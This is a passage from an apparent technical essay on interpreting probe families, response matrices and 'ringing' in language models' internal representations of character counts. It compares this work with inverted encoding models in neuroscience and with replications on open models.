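High accuracy across many values is not evidence of a curved or multidimensional code, because softmax probes also succeed on a straight line. Plots of the probabilities can mislead in the same way. In the straight-line example, the probability assigned to the value 3 is highest at x = 3 and falls off on both sides, and a heat map of the probabilities would show a diagonal band, even though every response is a straight line. The softmax creates this pattern, so researchers need to plot the responses before the softmax is applied.

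When the values lie on a circle, the responses themselves peak and fall off on both sides. If each value k sits at angle θ_k on a circle of radius 1, and its probe uses that position as the weight vector with a bias of zero, the probe's response to a point on the circle at angle θ is cos(θ − θ_k), which is highest at θ = θ_k.

In principle, a one-against-the-rest probe can isolate any value on a circle by setting a threshold just below its peak response. But with 150 values along a half circle, the response at the neighbouring value is 99.98% of the peak, so the boundary passes about a hundred times closer to the points than a softmax boundary midway between two neighbours does. A little noise is enough to make the independent probes fail, so their failure does not prove that the values lie on a line.

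A second test is the rank of the centred weight vectors, which is the number of independent directions they span. For a straight line, every centred weight vector is a multiple of the same direction, so the rank is one. For a circle, the rank is two. Noise in the fitted weights can raise the rank of a 150-probe family as high as 149, so it is more useful to measure how much of the variance the first few principal components capture. In Haiku, six components capture 82% of the variance of the 150 weight vectors. The choice of a shared vector does not affect this figure, because PCA normally subtracts the average first.

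The remaining 18% could be noise or further structure. A researcher could check by training two probe families on separate halves of the documents and keeping only the components that appear in both. A rank of one would not prove that the activations lie on a line. *The Shape of Beliefs* gives an example in which points lie on a spiral surface and their classes depend only on position along one axis. The probes all share one direction, although the surface is curved.

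Leaving out the bias can make a straight line look curved. Suppose that every activation has a constant part a, and that the value moves it along a perpendicular direction d, so that x = a + k·d, with a and d both of length 1. A probe without a bias can use the constant part instead. The weight vector

w_k = k·d − (k²/2)·a

produces the same responses as before. But these weight vectors lie on a parabola and have rank two, although the activations lie on a straight line. Penalising the bias has a milder version of the same effect. *The Shape of Beliefs* set all its biases to zero and saw no loss of performance, so the dimensions that it counts among its probes may include one that merely replaces the bias.

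A probe can transfer poorly to distant means even without curvature. For example, a probe trained to distinguish a mean of 300 from 350 has its threshold near 325. If the means lay on a straight line, 400 and 450 would both fall above this threshold, and accuracy on that pair would drop to 50%. *The Shape of Beliefs* treats the poor transfer of its probes as a sign of curvature. Keeping the direction and refitting only the threshold would distinguish curvature from a misplaced threshold, but the paper does not mention doing so.

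### Measuring errors on ordered values

The simplest score for a classifier is its exact accuracy, the share of tokens for which the correct probe has the highest response. For ordered values, accuracy depends heavily on their spacing. The probes in *The Shape of Beliefs* were right 87% of the time at the first layer and 99% at the last. The probes' means were spaced 50 apart, so each error was at least 50, and an error rate of 1% implies a root mean squared error of at least √(0.01 × 50²) = 5.

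Haiku's probes after layer 1 have the same root mean squared error, 5 characters, but their exact accuracy is probably far lower. If their errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, the probes would get the exact count right about 8% of the time, be within one character 24% of the time, and be within five characters 73% of the time. They are still informative, because always guessing the average count would give a root mean squared error of about 43 if the counts were evenly spread.

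An average error doesn't show which mistakes the probes make. Probes that were exactly right on 99% of tokens and off by 50 on the other 1% would also have a root mean squared error of 5. Many moderate errors seem more likely for Haiku, because its count features respond to broad ranges. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the error as a sign of noise in the representation itself. The error probably also grows along the line, as the features' ranges do. A plot of the error against the true count would show whether it does.

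Haiku may not distinguish 150 counts at this layer, even though there is a probe for each. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 characters, an ideal observer looking at one token could tell a count of 42 from 43 with only 54% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. For 42 and 52, accuracy would be 84%. The actual noise may be smaller, because the probes' own imperfections add to the measured error. Later layers may also hold a more precise count.

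The 150 probes are not clearly more accurate than the single regression from the same layer. The regression's R² implies an error of 5.3 characters if all counts are equally common, and about 4.3 if each line width contributes the same number of lines. This is not surprising, since regression minimises squared error directly and softmax training does not.

To calculate an error in characters, a researcher must turn the 150 probabilities into one number. Gurnee and colleagues do not specify how they did this for the error of 5. The choice matters most when the probabilities have two peaks. Suppose the probes give 40 a probability of 55% and 60 a probability of 45%. If these probabilities are right, predicting 40, the more likely value, maximises the exact accuracy but has a root mean squared error of 13.4. Predicting 49, the probability-weighted average, minimises the expected squared error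 and reduces the root mean squared error to 9.9, but it never gives the exact count.

Another option is to set a tolerance. Slatton and colleagues count a linear readout as successful only if its error is within a chosen limit for every point, then calculate how many neurons such a readout would need. In macaque recordings, a later visual area would need fewer neurons than an earlier one, for both the size and the position of objects. A simpler measure of this kind for a probe family is the share of tokens whose predicted count is within two or three characters of the true count. This is easy to relate to the task, because a small error affects the line break only when the next word barely fits or barely fails to fit.

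The probabilities also need checking. A well-calibrated family is right on 40% of the tokens where its top probability is 40%. scikit-learn recommends softmax partly for calibration, because its training loss is a proper scoring rule, which means the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. One-against-the-rest training does not produce a coherent set of probabilities across the classes. Softmax probes can still be overconfident if the penalty is too weak and underconfident if it is too strong, and their biases reflect how common each value was in the training data.

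For ordered values, a useful check is how often the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the predicted distribution contains the true value. It should do so about 80% of the time. Low and high counts need separate checks, because a family could reach nearly 80% overall by covering 95% of the low counts and only 60% of the high ones. Its probabilities would then understate how uncertain the count becomes towards the end of a long line.

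## Reading the average response of each probe to each value

The response matrix is the table of average responses, with one row per probe and one column per true value. For Haiku's 150 count probes, it has 22,500 entries. The entry in row 75 and column 80 is the average response of the probe for 75 to all tokens with a count of 80 in documents left out of training.

Gurnee and colleagues plotted this matrix as a heat map. The highest responses form a band along the diagonal, where the true count matches the probe's value. The band widens as the count rises, so the probe for 120 responds to a broader range of counts than the probe for 30. Fainter bands run alongside it, because the responses rise again at more distant counts.

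### What the matrix contains

Each entry depends on the test activations only through a class mean. Let μ_c be the class mean for the value c. Because a probe is linear, averaging its responses gives the same result as applying it to the average activation:

R(k, c) = average of (w_k·x + b_k) over tokens with value c = w_k·μ_c + b_k

A researcher who has saved the class means can therefore compute the whole matrix without going back to the individual tokens. For the same reason, the matrix does not show how widely the tokens scatter around those means. Scatter in the training data influences the weight vectors, but so does the penalty, so nobody can work out the scatter from the matrix.

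Each column shows every probe's average response at one true value, and its highest entry gives the family's prediction for the average activation at that value. Each row shows one probe's average response at every true value, and plotting the row gives the probe's response curve. If every column has its highest entry on the diagonal, the family classifies the class means correctly, but only rows that rise to a peak and then fall are a sign of a bent representation.

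Researchers should centre the weights and biases before plotting, because a vector v shared by all the probes adds v·μ_c to every entry in column c, which can tilt or bend all the rows. Also subtracting each row's average removes the effect of the probe's bias and makes the shapes of the rows easier to compare, but the columns then no longer show which probe has the highest average response to each value.

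### Averaging probabilities instead

Researchers can also apply the softmax to each token's responses and then average the probabilities. The softmax is not linear, so this average does depend on the scatter. Take the five probes from the straight-line example, with responses kx − k²/2, and suppose that the tokens with a true value of 3 have an average activation of exactly 3. The average responses of the five probes are then 2.5, 4, 4.5, 4 and 2.5, however the tokens scatter. The average probabilities, rounded to the nearest percent, vary a great deal:

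| Activations of the tokens | Probe for 1 | Probe for 2 | Probe for 3 | Probe for 4 | Probe for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 3 | 5% | 24% | 40% | 24% | 5% |
| Half at 2, half at 4 | 13% | 24% | 26% | 24% | 13% |
| Half at 1, half at 5 | 29% | 18% | 8% | 18% | 29% |

In the bottom row, the probes almost never favour the correct value, but the response matrix looks the same as when every token lies exactly at 3. Plotting both the responses and the probabilities is useful because the responses show how the class means are arranged, while the probabilities show how uncertain the probes are about individual tokens.

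### What the width of a response curve depends on

A very precise representation can produce broad response curves, so the width of the diagonal band is not a reliable measure of the precision of the model's count. Suppose the class means for 150 counts are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, as in the earlier circle example. Each probe's response is then the cosine of the angle between the true count and the probe's own count, and it falls to half its peak at 60 degrees, which is 25 counts away.

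How accurately the probes identify the count depends on how widely tokens scatter around their class means. Neighbouring means are about 0.042 apart. If the scatter has a standard deviation of 0.005 in each direction, the probes almost always identify the exact count, but at 0.4 they typically miss by about ten counts. The average response falls to half its peak at 25 counts in both cases.

Response curves can also be very narrow even when the activations for neighbouring counts are nearly identical. If all tokens with the same count had the same activation, and no count's mean activation were an exact linear combination of the others, least-squares probes could output 1 at their own count and 0 at every other count. Each response curve would then be one count wide.

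### A dispute over brain scans

Neuroscientists have argued about the same problem in brain imaging. Functional MRI measures changes linked to blood flow in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons. To build an inverted encoding model, a researcher assumes a set of channels, each tuned to one stimulus value, such as one angle of a striped pattern, and uses regression to estimate how much each channel contributes to each voxel. The researcher then runs the fitted model backwards on new scans to estimate the channels' responses, and plots them as a curve around the true angle.

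*Inverted encoding models of human population response conflate noise and neural tuning width* (Liu, Cable and Gardner, 2017) reports scans of six people looking at striped patterns with a contrast of 80% or 20%. In animals, the range of angles to which a single neuron responds does not change with contrast. But the curves from the scans were wider at low contrast, with a half-width at half height of 42.0 degrees, compared with 25.6 degrees at high contrast. A looser rule for selecting voxels increased these widths to 49.9 and 30.6 degrees.

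The team then simulated neurons whose tuning never changed, and added enough noise to match the high-contrast curve. In the real scans, responses were 42.2% weaker at low contrast. Weakening the simulated responses by the same amount gave a reasonable match to the broader curve without further adjustment, so the weaker signal was enough to explain the broadening. As the simulated noise approached zero, the curves took on the width of the assumed channels, whatever the neurons' tuning. The same effect appears in the least-squares example, where the labels determine the width.

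In *Inverted Encoding Models Assay Population-Level Stimulus Representations, Not Single-Unit Neural Tuning*, Sprague, Adam and colleagues (2018) agreed that the curves cannot reveal the tuning of single neurons, but replied that the method is meant to compare how a whole population of neurons represents a stimulus under different conditions. They also pointed out that Liu and colleagues had fitted a separate model for each contrast, so the difference between the curves could come from the fitted models, the test scans or both. They recommended fitting one model and applying it unchanged to every condition.

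Gardner and Liu (2019), in *Inverted Encoding Models Reconstruct an Arbitrary Model Response, Not the Stimulus*, objected that the curves do not describe the population either. Any invertible matrix P can mix the channels into a new set. The new model predicts the scans exactly as well, and its estimated responses are the old ones multiplied by P. Gardner and Liu chose a P that gave every channel two peaks. At low noise, the resulting curve also had two peaks, although every simulated neuron had only one. They recommend instead calculating the probability of each stimulus given the scan. In their simulations, this probability had a single peak at the true angle even when the channels had two.

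Sprague, Boynton and Serences (2019), in *The Importance of Considering Model Choices When Interpreting Results in Computational Neuroimaging*, accepted the mathematics but argued that the results are not arbitrary once a researcher has stated the model. They simulated two conditions, one with neural responses 1.8 times as strong as the other. The stronger condition produced higher curves whether the model used single-peaked or double-peaked channels. They conceded that changes in width are harder to interpret, because broader tuning and uneven changes in response strength can both cause them. They also found the shape of the curve informative when each assumed channel responds to only one value. Such a model has no built-in smoothness, so a gradual fall-off suggests that the brain represents nearby values similarly.

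Probe families have single-value labels like these, so the gradual fall-off in Haiku's response curves is good evidence that nearby counts have similar activations. But Gardner and Liu's objection still applies to the exact width of the curves. For example, a researcher could replace each weight vector with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. This change is invertible, so it loses no information about the count, but it broadens the response curves.

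The same freedom exists in Modell's work on release dates in Llama 2-7b, because the method determines the readable functions of the date only up to a rotation. Modell obtained the functions that pick out single decades by rotating the top five so that each would be close to zero over most of the range.

Widths are safest to compare when the probes stay fixed and only the test text changes. Comparing the probes for 30 and 120 is less safe, because they have different weight vectors and may have had very different numbers of training examples. Unlike researchers who study brain scans, those who study language models can record the activations exactly, so they can measure the distances between class means and the scatter around them directly.

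### Why the curves may widen at high counts

The widening in Haiku has at least three possible explanations. Haiku may code high counts more coarsely, with less distance between the activations for neighbouring counts. Its counting errors may grow because small errors accumulate along the line. Or the probes for high counts may be less precise because only wide lines contain high counts, which left fewer examples to train those probes on.

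Counting errors can widen the response curves even though the matrix depends only on class means. If Haiku sometimes represents a count of 42 as 37 or 47, the class mean for 42 includes activations typical of those other counts. Averaging removes random scatter unrelated to the count, but it doesn't remove the effect of these errors.

Suppose that a probe's response to Haiku's internal estimate of the count follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3. If the estimate differs from the true count by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5, the average response at each true count follows a wider bell curve, with a standard deviation of

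√(3² + 5²) ≈ 5.8

At a higher count, a measured width of 7.1 could mean that the code has widened from 3 to 5 while the error has stayed at 5, or that the error has grown from 5 to 6.4 while the code has stayed at 3. Both would produce the same response curve.

Accumulated errors would probably grow more slowly than the count. If each token adds an independent error of similar size, the total error grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so it doubles as the count goes from 30 to 120. If the code has width 3 and the error rises from 3 to 6, the measured width would rise from 4.2 to 6.7.

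*Theory of Neural Coding Predicts an Upper Bound on Estimates of Memory Variability* explains that the spread of errors in decoding a value from a population of neurons depends on both the population's total activity and how narrowly the cells are tuned. A larger decoding error at high counts could likewise come from a noisier code or a coarser one, so measuring the error at each count would not be enough to identify the cause.

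To test whether a shortage of examples makes the curves widen, a researcher can train the probes on the same number of tokens for each count, for example by using only counts up to 75 in lines of 80 characters or more. If the curves still widen between 10 and 70, sample size is not the reason.

To check for accumulated errors, the researcher can compute the response matrix twice with the same probes, once for all test tokens and once for only those where the tokens so far in the line have been about average length. Gurnee and colleagues found that Haiku's early attention heads estimate the count roughly by multiplying the number of tokens in the line by an average token length of about four characters, then correcting for long or short tokens. The estimate should therefore be most accurate for the second set.

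| Explanation | Equal training examples for each count | Only test lines with typical token lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Coarser coding | Widening remains | Widening remains |
| Accumulated counting errors | Widening remains | Widening shrinks |
| Fewer training examples | Widening shrinks | Widening remains |

If the widening shrinks in the second test, accumulated errors are probably part of the cause. If it remains, the result is harder to interpret, because Haiku's counting errors may not come only from unusual token lengths. The widening may also have several causes.

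Simulation is another way to compare the explanations. *Neural tuning instantiates prior expectations in the human visual system* considers two ways the brain might represent horizontal and vertical lines more precisely than slanted ones: through narrower tuning or through more neurons. The study simulated brain recordings for both and ran the same inverted analysis on the simulated and real recordings. For Haiku, a researcher could simulate activations with a coarser code or with growing errors, train 150 probes on each version, and see which version better reproduces both the response matrix and the average probabilities.

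The width also changes between layers. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes after each of Haiku's first four layers and plotted the cosine similarity of the probes for 30, 60, 90 and 120 with every other probe. The peaks became sharper with each layer. The labels were the same at every layer, so the sharpening probably comes from changes in the activations. Either better spacing between counts or smaller counting errors could produce it.

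### Ten features over the same range

Haiku's ten character-count features are a useful comparison because nobody chose their number or which counts they cover, whereas the researcher chooses the number of probes. The features come from a dictionary of 10 million features that Gurnee and colleagues trained without character counts.

The features' curves also widen at higher counts. In the aluminum prompt, two features are active on the word "called", one for counts of about 35 to 55 and the other for about 45 to 65. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location, and note that biological number perception is often coarser for larger numbers. Because the features widen too, the probes' training sample is less likely to be the whole explanation, although very long lines may also be rare in the text used to train the dictionary.

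A feature's curve is not directly comparable to a row of the response matrix, because a feature stays at zero until its input passes a threshold. Its average activation therefore depends on the scatter of the tokens as well as their mean. If the class mean for 60 lies just below the threshold, some tokens with that count will still activate the feature. Feature curves are more like averaged softmax probabilities, which also depend on the scatter.

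The number of features might also depend on the size of the dictionary. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small dictionaries on points around a circle and found that larger ones could lower their training loss by covering the circle with more, narrower features. In a separate simulation, a single curve took up so much capacity that a dictionary with room for 100 million features learned only 3 million distinct ones in the data. But when the points in the small-dictionary experiment also varied in distance from the origin, the dictionaries did not cover the shape with more, narrower features. The paper leaves open which case is closer to real models.

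For Haiku's character count, Gurnee and colleagues found no such proliferation. Three dictionaries of different sizes contained features with very similar curves, including the gradual widening. They therefore call this division of the range "canonical", and suggest that the start of the line anchors it because the count cannot go lower. But some features split by line width, so ten is not the total number of features that depend on the count.

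Other models may not have such a stable set of features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied features in Llama 3.1 8B for continuous concepts such as temperature. As in Haiku, many features responded to only part of the range. For example, one feature is active for cold weather and another for extreme heat, according to *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work. But the features divided some parts of a range more finely than necessary, and several redundant features covered other parts. Bhalla and colleagues argue that separate training runs can divide the same curve in different but equally valid ways.

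The width of a feature's curve can also depend partly on the researcher's training settings, as the width of a probe's curve does. In experiments on artificial data, Bhalla and colleagues varied how many features could be active at once. With about four, a small group of features represented each shape together. With many more, redundant features were active at each point and individual features became less specific. Changing only the size of Haiku's dictionary is a weaker test of whether the ten features are canonical than retraining it from different random starting points and with different limits on the number of active features.

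## Why probes respond again at distant values

Haiku's response matrix has two faint bands on each side of the diagonal, where the probes respond again to distant counts. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing, a term from signal processing for an oscillation that follows a sharp peak.

The team found the same pattern when it compared the vectors for different counts directly, using cosine similarity. It compared the class means, the probes' weight vectors, and the decoder vectors of the ten sparse features (the directions these features add to a reconstructed activation). In all three sets, vectors for nearby counts are similar. As the counts get further apart, the cosine similarity becomes negative and then positive again.

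The negative similarities alone would mean little, because centred vectors sum to zero, so some of their dot products must be negative. But centring does not force the similarity to become positive again at distant counts. If the counts lay on a straight line, for example, the similarity would stay at −1 for every count on the other side of the average.

### 150 counts in a few dimensions

Gurnee and colleagues attribute the distant responses to a shortage of dimensions. Six components capture 95% of the variance of Haiku's class means and 82% of the variance of the probe weights. The vectors for 150 counts would need 150 dimensions to all be at right angles to each other, and six dimensions allow at most six such vectors. For any set of vectors in d dimensions, the average squared cosine over all pairs, counting each vector paired with itself, is at least 1/d. Considerable overlap is therefore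 unavoidable with few dimensions, and making nearby counts less similar pushes some of that overlap out to more distant ones.

The team illustrates this with points on a circle. Suppose 150 points are evenly spaced around it, and each point's vector is similar to those of its close neighbours and at right angles to all the others. Each row of the table of similarities then contains the same narrow peak, shifted one place from the row before. The principal components of such a table are always waves around the circle: a constant, then a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle, then a pair that completes two, and so on. The strength of each wave is the corresponding Fourier coefficient of the peak.

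Keeping the five strongest components leaves the constant and the first two pairs. If the peak is narrow, these five are nearly equal in strength. Treating them as exactly equal, the point at angle t_k gets the vector

(1, √2 cos t_k, √2 sin t_k, √2 cos 2t_k, √2 sin 2t_k) / √5

and two points separated by an angle t have the similarity

(1 + 2 cos t + 2 cos 2t) / 5

One step around the circle is 2.4 degrees. The similarity starts at 1, reaches 0 at 30 steps, falls to −0.25 at 43 or 44 steps, and rises to 0.2 at 75 steps, on the opposite side of the circle. The number of dimensions determines how the pattern looks:

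| Dimensions kept | First zero | Lowest point before any return | Next peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 steps | −0.33 at 75 steps | none |
| 5 | 30 steps | −0.25 at about 44 steps | 0.20 at 75 steps |
| 7 | 21 steps | −0.23 at about 31 steps | 0.16 at about 53 steps |

All the waves are highest at distance zero, where they add up to the peak. Further away, some are positive and some negative, and with all 150 components they would cancel exactly. Without the fast waves, the cancellation is incomplete, and the remainder is the ringing. Approximating a signal that has a sharp edge with only the first few terms of its Fourier series produces ringing for the same reason.

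Assuming equal strengths makes little difference here. If the original similarity falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over 12 steps, the one-cycle waves have 98% of the constant's strength and the two-cycle waves 92%. With these strengths, the similarity dips to −0.23 and rises again to 0.18.

### Sharper peaks and higher rings

The relative strength of the waves also affects the ringing. Suppose that the two-cycle waves count only half as much as the others:

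(1 + 2 cos t + cos 2t) / 4

The similarity now takes 37.5 steps to reach zero, dips to only −0.125, and returns to zero at 75 steps without becoming positive. Strengthening the faster waves both narrows the central peak and raises the rings.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the secondary peaks in the probes' similarities rise over Haiku's first four layers as the central peaks sharpen. The sharper central peaks should help Haiku estimate the count. The secondary peaks could in principle cause an attention head to match the wrong counts, but the softmax that turns matching scores into attention gives disproportionate weight to the highest score, so these much smaller peaks have little influence.

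The team also produced ringing without choosing any waves in advance, by simulating 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions. Each point was attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve, and their similarities showed two rings. Narrowing the zone of attraction or adding dimensions increased the curvature and the ringing. In three dimensions, the curve looked like the seam of a baseball. Forces of this kind do not always lead to the best curve, because the simulation can get stuck in poorer arrangements.

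Haiku's curve is more like the Fourier construction than like a typical simulated curve. In the Fourier construction, one linear transformation moves every point to the next by rotating each cosine and sine pair, which is generally not possible for the simulated curves. In Haiku, an attention head that detects the end of the line slides the character count curve along itself, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. Fourier waves also explain at most 10% less of the variance of Haiku's curve than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible. Some shortfall is expected because waves of a fixed frequency cannot reproduce the widening at high counts.

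### What the case for optimality assumes

Gurnee and colleagues describe rippled representations as optimal. In the circle example, "optimal" means precisely that keeping the five strongest components matches the original table of similarities as closely as any placement of the points in five dimensions can, measured by the sum of squared errors over all pairs. How well this result applies to Haiku depends on several assumptions.

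The most important assumption is the original table itself, in which neighbouring counts should have similar vectors and all other pairs should be at right angles. Some similarity between neighbours is useful, since a small counting error then causes only a small change in the vector. But line breaking doesn't obviously require the vectors for distant counts to be at right angles. A similarity of −0.5 between 20 and 120 would distinguish them even better.

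The argument also assumes a measure of error that gives every pair of counts the same weight, but low counts are more common in real text, and a mistake matters mainly near the end of a line. It takes the number of dimensions as given, so it doesn't explain why Haiku uses about six. The team also put the counts on a circle to avoid dealing with the ends, which makes the last count next to the first, whereas a line of text has a beginning and an end.

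The 95% figure describes the vectors Haiku ends up with. It doesn't measure how much detail a code with more dimensions could have held, so it doesn't show how close Haiku comes to this ideal either. In the example with a 12-step peak, the five strongest components keep only 38% of the squared length of the original vectors, but PCA on the resulting five-dimensional vectors would still find all of their variance in at most five components.

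### PCA finds waves in any smooth data

Some of these findings have a simpler explanation. PCA tends to produce waves whenever data change smoothly, even when nothing in the data oscillates. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss the neuroscientist Maxwell Shinn's demonstration of these "phantom oscillations". They note that very different datasets can have similar components, and that plotting one strong component against another often gives a shape that seems meaningful.

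*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives an example from brain recordings. Suppose that many neurons follow the same signal z(t), but that the researchers recorded them in different sessions, so that neuron i is off by a small time shift τ_i. Its response is approximately

a_i·z(t) + a_i·τ_i·z′(t)

where a_i is the neuron's sensitivity and z′ is the signal's rate of change. PCA now finds a second component that follows z′, although there is only one signal. Small shifts between the parts of Haiku's activations could create additional components in the same way. In Haiku, however, the shifts would be a real property of the model, since researchers record the whole activation at once.

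The clearest comparison is with a random walk, in which every step goes in a new random direction. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) points out that the principal components of a random walk are Fourier waves. The first is half a cosine cycle, which only rises or only falls along the walk, and the second is a full cycle. In many dimensions, the nth component holds a share of the variance equal to 6/(π²n²), so the first three hold 83% and the first six 91%. Haiku's 95% in six components and the curved path in the plots are not far from what a random walk would produce.

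The cosine similarities are harder to explain this way. Let s and t be two positions on a long random walk, measured from 0 at its start to 1 at its end, with s before t. After centring, the expected dot product of their vectors is proportional to

1/3 − t + (s² + t²)/2

For a fixed s, this falls until t = 1, so once the similarity becomes negative, it stays negative, but in Haiku the similarities become positive again. This comparison uses the vectors themselves, so plotting them along principal components cannot have created the effect.

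Ringing is therefore evidence against a random walk, but not against every kind of smooth data. A process made of a few slow waves of similar strength, and no faster ones, would also ring. Gurnee and colleagues did not compare Haiku's rings with those of simulated smooth data. The class means and sparse features are better evidence than the probes, because a probe's weight vector can differ from the direction in which the model stores a count.

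Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) faced the same objection in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, where they found a helix in networks trained to predict the properties of atomic nuclei. They gave two replies. First, the network kept most of its accuracy when they set all but the leading components of the activations to zero and ran the rest of the network. Second, the components had more structure than phantom oscillations would. For example, those for the number of protons separated even numbers from odd ones.

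Only the first reply works well for Haiku. According to Kitouni and colleagues, phantom oscillations typically have a different frequency in each component, with the slower waves explaining more of the variance, and Haiku's components fit this description quite well. But changing the count within the six-dimensional subspace changes Haiku's line breaks, so those dimensions matter to the model, though the experiment doesn't explain why the vectors ring. Carroll and colleagues were similarly cautious about their own plots. They trusted a turning point only because a separate measure, the model's error on other data, turned at the same time.

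### Waves from the statistics of text

The waves could also originate in the training text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied words for months, years and places. They began with word embeddings, vectors that a simple model learns from how often pairs of words occur near each other. These vectors approximately reproduce the quantity

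log [P(i, j) / (P(i)·P(j))]

where P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j occur together, and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities.

For months, this quantity depends mainly on the time between them. Months that are one apart, such as April and May, occur together more often than months that are six apart, such as April and October. The table of values therefore has the same form as in the circle example. Each row is a shifted copy of the others, and the table's components are again waves. Karkada and colleagues proved that the embeddings must then form a loop, and found close matches in large language models. Years have a beginning and an end, so they form an open curve instead.

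The account also predicts how strong each wave is. In Wikipedia, the association between two months or two years falls off roughly exponentially with the distance between them. If it is proportional to exp(−distance/σ), a wave with wavenumber k has a variance proportional to

2σ / (1 + σ²k²)

Slow waves have small k, so they are the strongest. In plots of the first two components, they create the circle or open loop, and the faster waves add the ripples.

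Karkada and colleagues removed all information about how often months occur together, but the embeddings still placed the months in a circle in the right order. Other words preserved the pattern, because "ski" occurs more often with December and "beach" with August. The circle did not return when the only words added to the months were the numbers from one to seventeen, which have no season.

This account is hard to apply to character counts because no word stands for a count of 42 in the way that "April", which has its own embedding, stands for a month. Almost any word can also occur at almost any point in a line. The nearest equivalent to a seasonal word is probably the line break, which becomes more likely as the line fills. A version of the theory for character counts would have to start from what the count helps to predict instead of from which words occur together. Gurnee and colleagues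 also found ringing in probes for the row and column numbers of tables, which, like character counts, generally do not appear in the text.

The three explanations overlap, since each involves similarities that depend mainly on distance, but they differ in some of their predictions:

| Explanation | Does the similarity become positive again at a distance? | What should alter the curve |
|---|---|---|
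| PCA applied to smooth data | Not for a random walk | Which counts the researcher includes |
| A limited number of dimensions | Yes, with enough waves of similar strength | The number of dimensions, or how precisely the model needs to count |
| Statistics of the text | Not if similarity falls off exponentially and the vectors keep all their dimensions | How quickly associations in the training text fall off |

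According to the entry for text statistics, an exponential fall-off produces Haiku's ringing only if the number of dimensions is also limited. Adding that limit would combine the second explanation with the third, and the combination may well be right for months and years. For character counts, a limited number of dimensions currently fits best, because it explains both the positive returns and the higher rings in later layers.

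### Results from open models

Haiku's weights are not public, so T-Tech's study of seven open models is a useful check. T-Tech fitted a regression at every layer, ran PCA on the class means at the best layer, and measured how often a model's top prediction contained a line break where one belonged.

| Model | Best layer | Best R² | Variance in three components | Line breaks predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
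| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% | 62.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% | – |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% | 36.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% | 64–75% across the Gemma-3 family |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% | 12–20% across the GPT-2 family |

The count becomes readable at a later layer than in Haiku, where a regression after layer 1 already reached an R² of 0.985. R² is also a poor predictor of how well a model breaks lines. The two Pythia models have nearly the same R², but the larger one predicts far more of the breaks. Gemma-3-4B has a low R² even though its family does well at the task. Model size doesn't reliably predict performance either, since the largest GPT-2 model gets 19.7% of the breaks right and the much smaller Pythia-410m gets 63.8%. T-Tech suspects that differences in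 training data are responsible.

In six of the seven models, three components account for between 94% and 98% of the variance, compared with 83% for a random walk, so their curves are smoother than a random walk. Because so little variance lies outside these components, these models may ring less than Haiku or not at all. T-Tech's study supports the curved path but does not test the ringing, because T-Tech did not train probe families or report cosine similarities.

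### A period close to the line width

The class means of Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma-2 appeared to make a full turn about every 155 characters. T-Tech calculated each mean's angle in the plane of the first two components, fitted a straight line to the angles, and calculated the period from the slope. (T-Tech gives the unit as tokens, but its positions are character counts.) A period so close to the line width could mean that the models represent the count as a position in a cycle as long as the line.

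The alternative is that the curve is only smooth. In that case, the first two components would be roughly half a cosine cycle and a full one:

cos(πs) and r·cos(2πs)

Here s runs from 0 at the start of the line to 1 at the end, and r is the size of the second wave relative to the first. From one end to the other, the angle turns by 180° + 2·arctan(r), which is at most 270° because r is at most 1. For a random walk, r is ½ and the turn is 233°. Even at the maximum of 270° over 150 characters, a full circle would take 200 characters, which seems to rule out this explanation for a period of 155.

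However, T-Tech's method fits a slope to the angle instead of measuring the turn from end to end. The angle of the two cosines changes very little near the ends of the line, so the fitted slope is steeper than the average rate. Applied to the cosine curves, the method gives a period of about 170 characters for r = 1 and 184 for a random walk. Both figures are much closer to 155 than 200 is.

T-Tech's other measurements point the same way. It reports the average change in angle from one count to the next, and multiplying this by the 149 steps gives the total turn:

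| Curve | Total turn | Fitted period | R² of the straight-line fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 289° | 154.7 | 0.983 |
| Qwen3-8B | 283° | 154.2 | 0.977 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 262° | 155.1 | 0.930 |
| GPT-2 | 271° | 177.1 | 0.894 |
| Half and full cosine, r = 1 | 270° | about 170 | 0.99 |
| Random walk | 233° | about 184 | 0.98 |
| Exponential fall-off, σ = 7.5 characters | 286° | about 156 | 0.98 |
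| Steady rotation with a period of 155 | 346° | 155 | 1 |

If the models rotated steadily with a period of 155, they would turn by about 346 degrees. They turn by only 262 to 289 degrees, so the rotation must slow down somewhere, as it does near the ends of the cosine curves. The cosine curves fit about as well as the straight line, so the line's good fit is not evidence of steady rotation.

The row for an exponential fall-off uses the formula that Karkada and colleagues derived for an open range such as years. When similarity drops by about two thirds every 7.5 characters, the formula nearly reproduces the results for Llama, although it includes no cycle or line width. Doubling that distance to 15 characters changes the turn only to 280 degrees and the period to about 161. The formula does not describe Llama's representation as a whole, because with σ at 7.5 characters its first three components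 would hold only 28% of the variance, whereas in Llama they hold 97%. But the match does show that a fitted period near 155 can arise without any cycle tied to the line.

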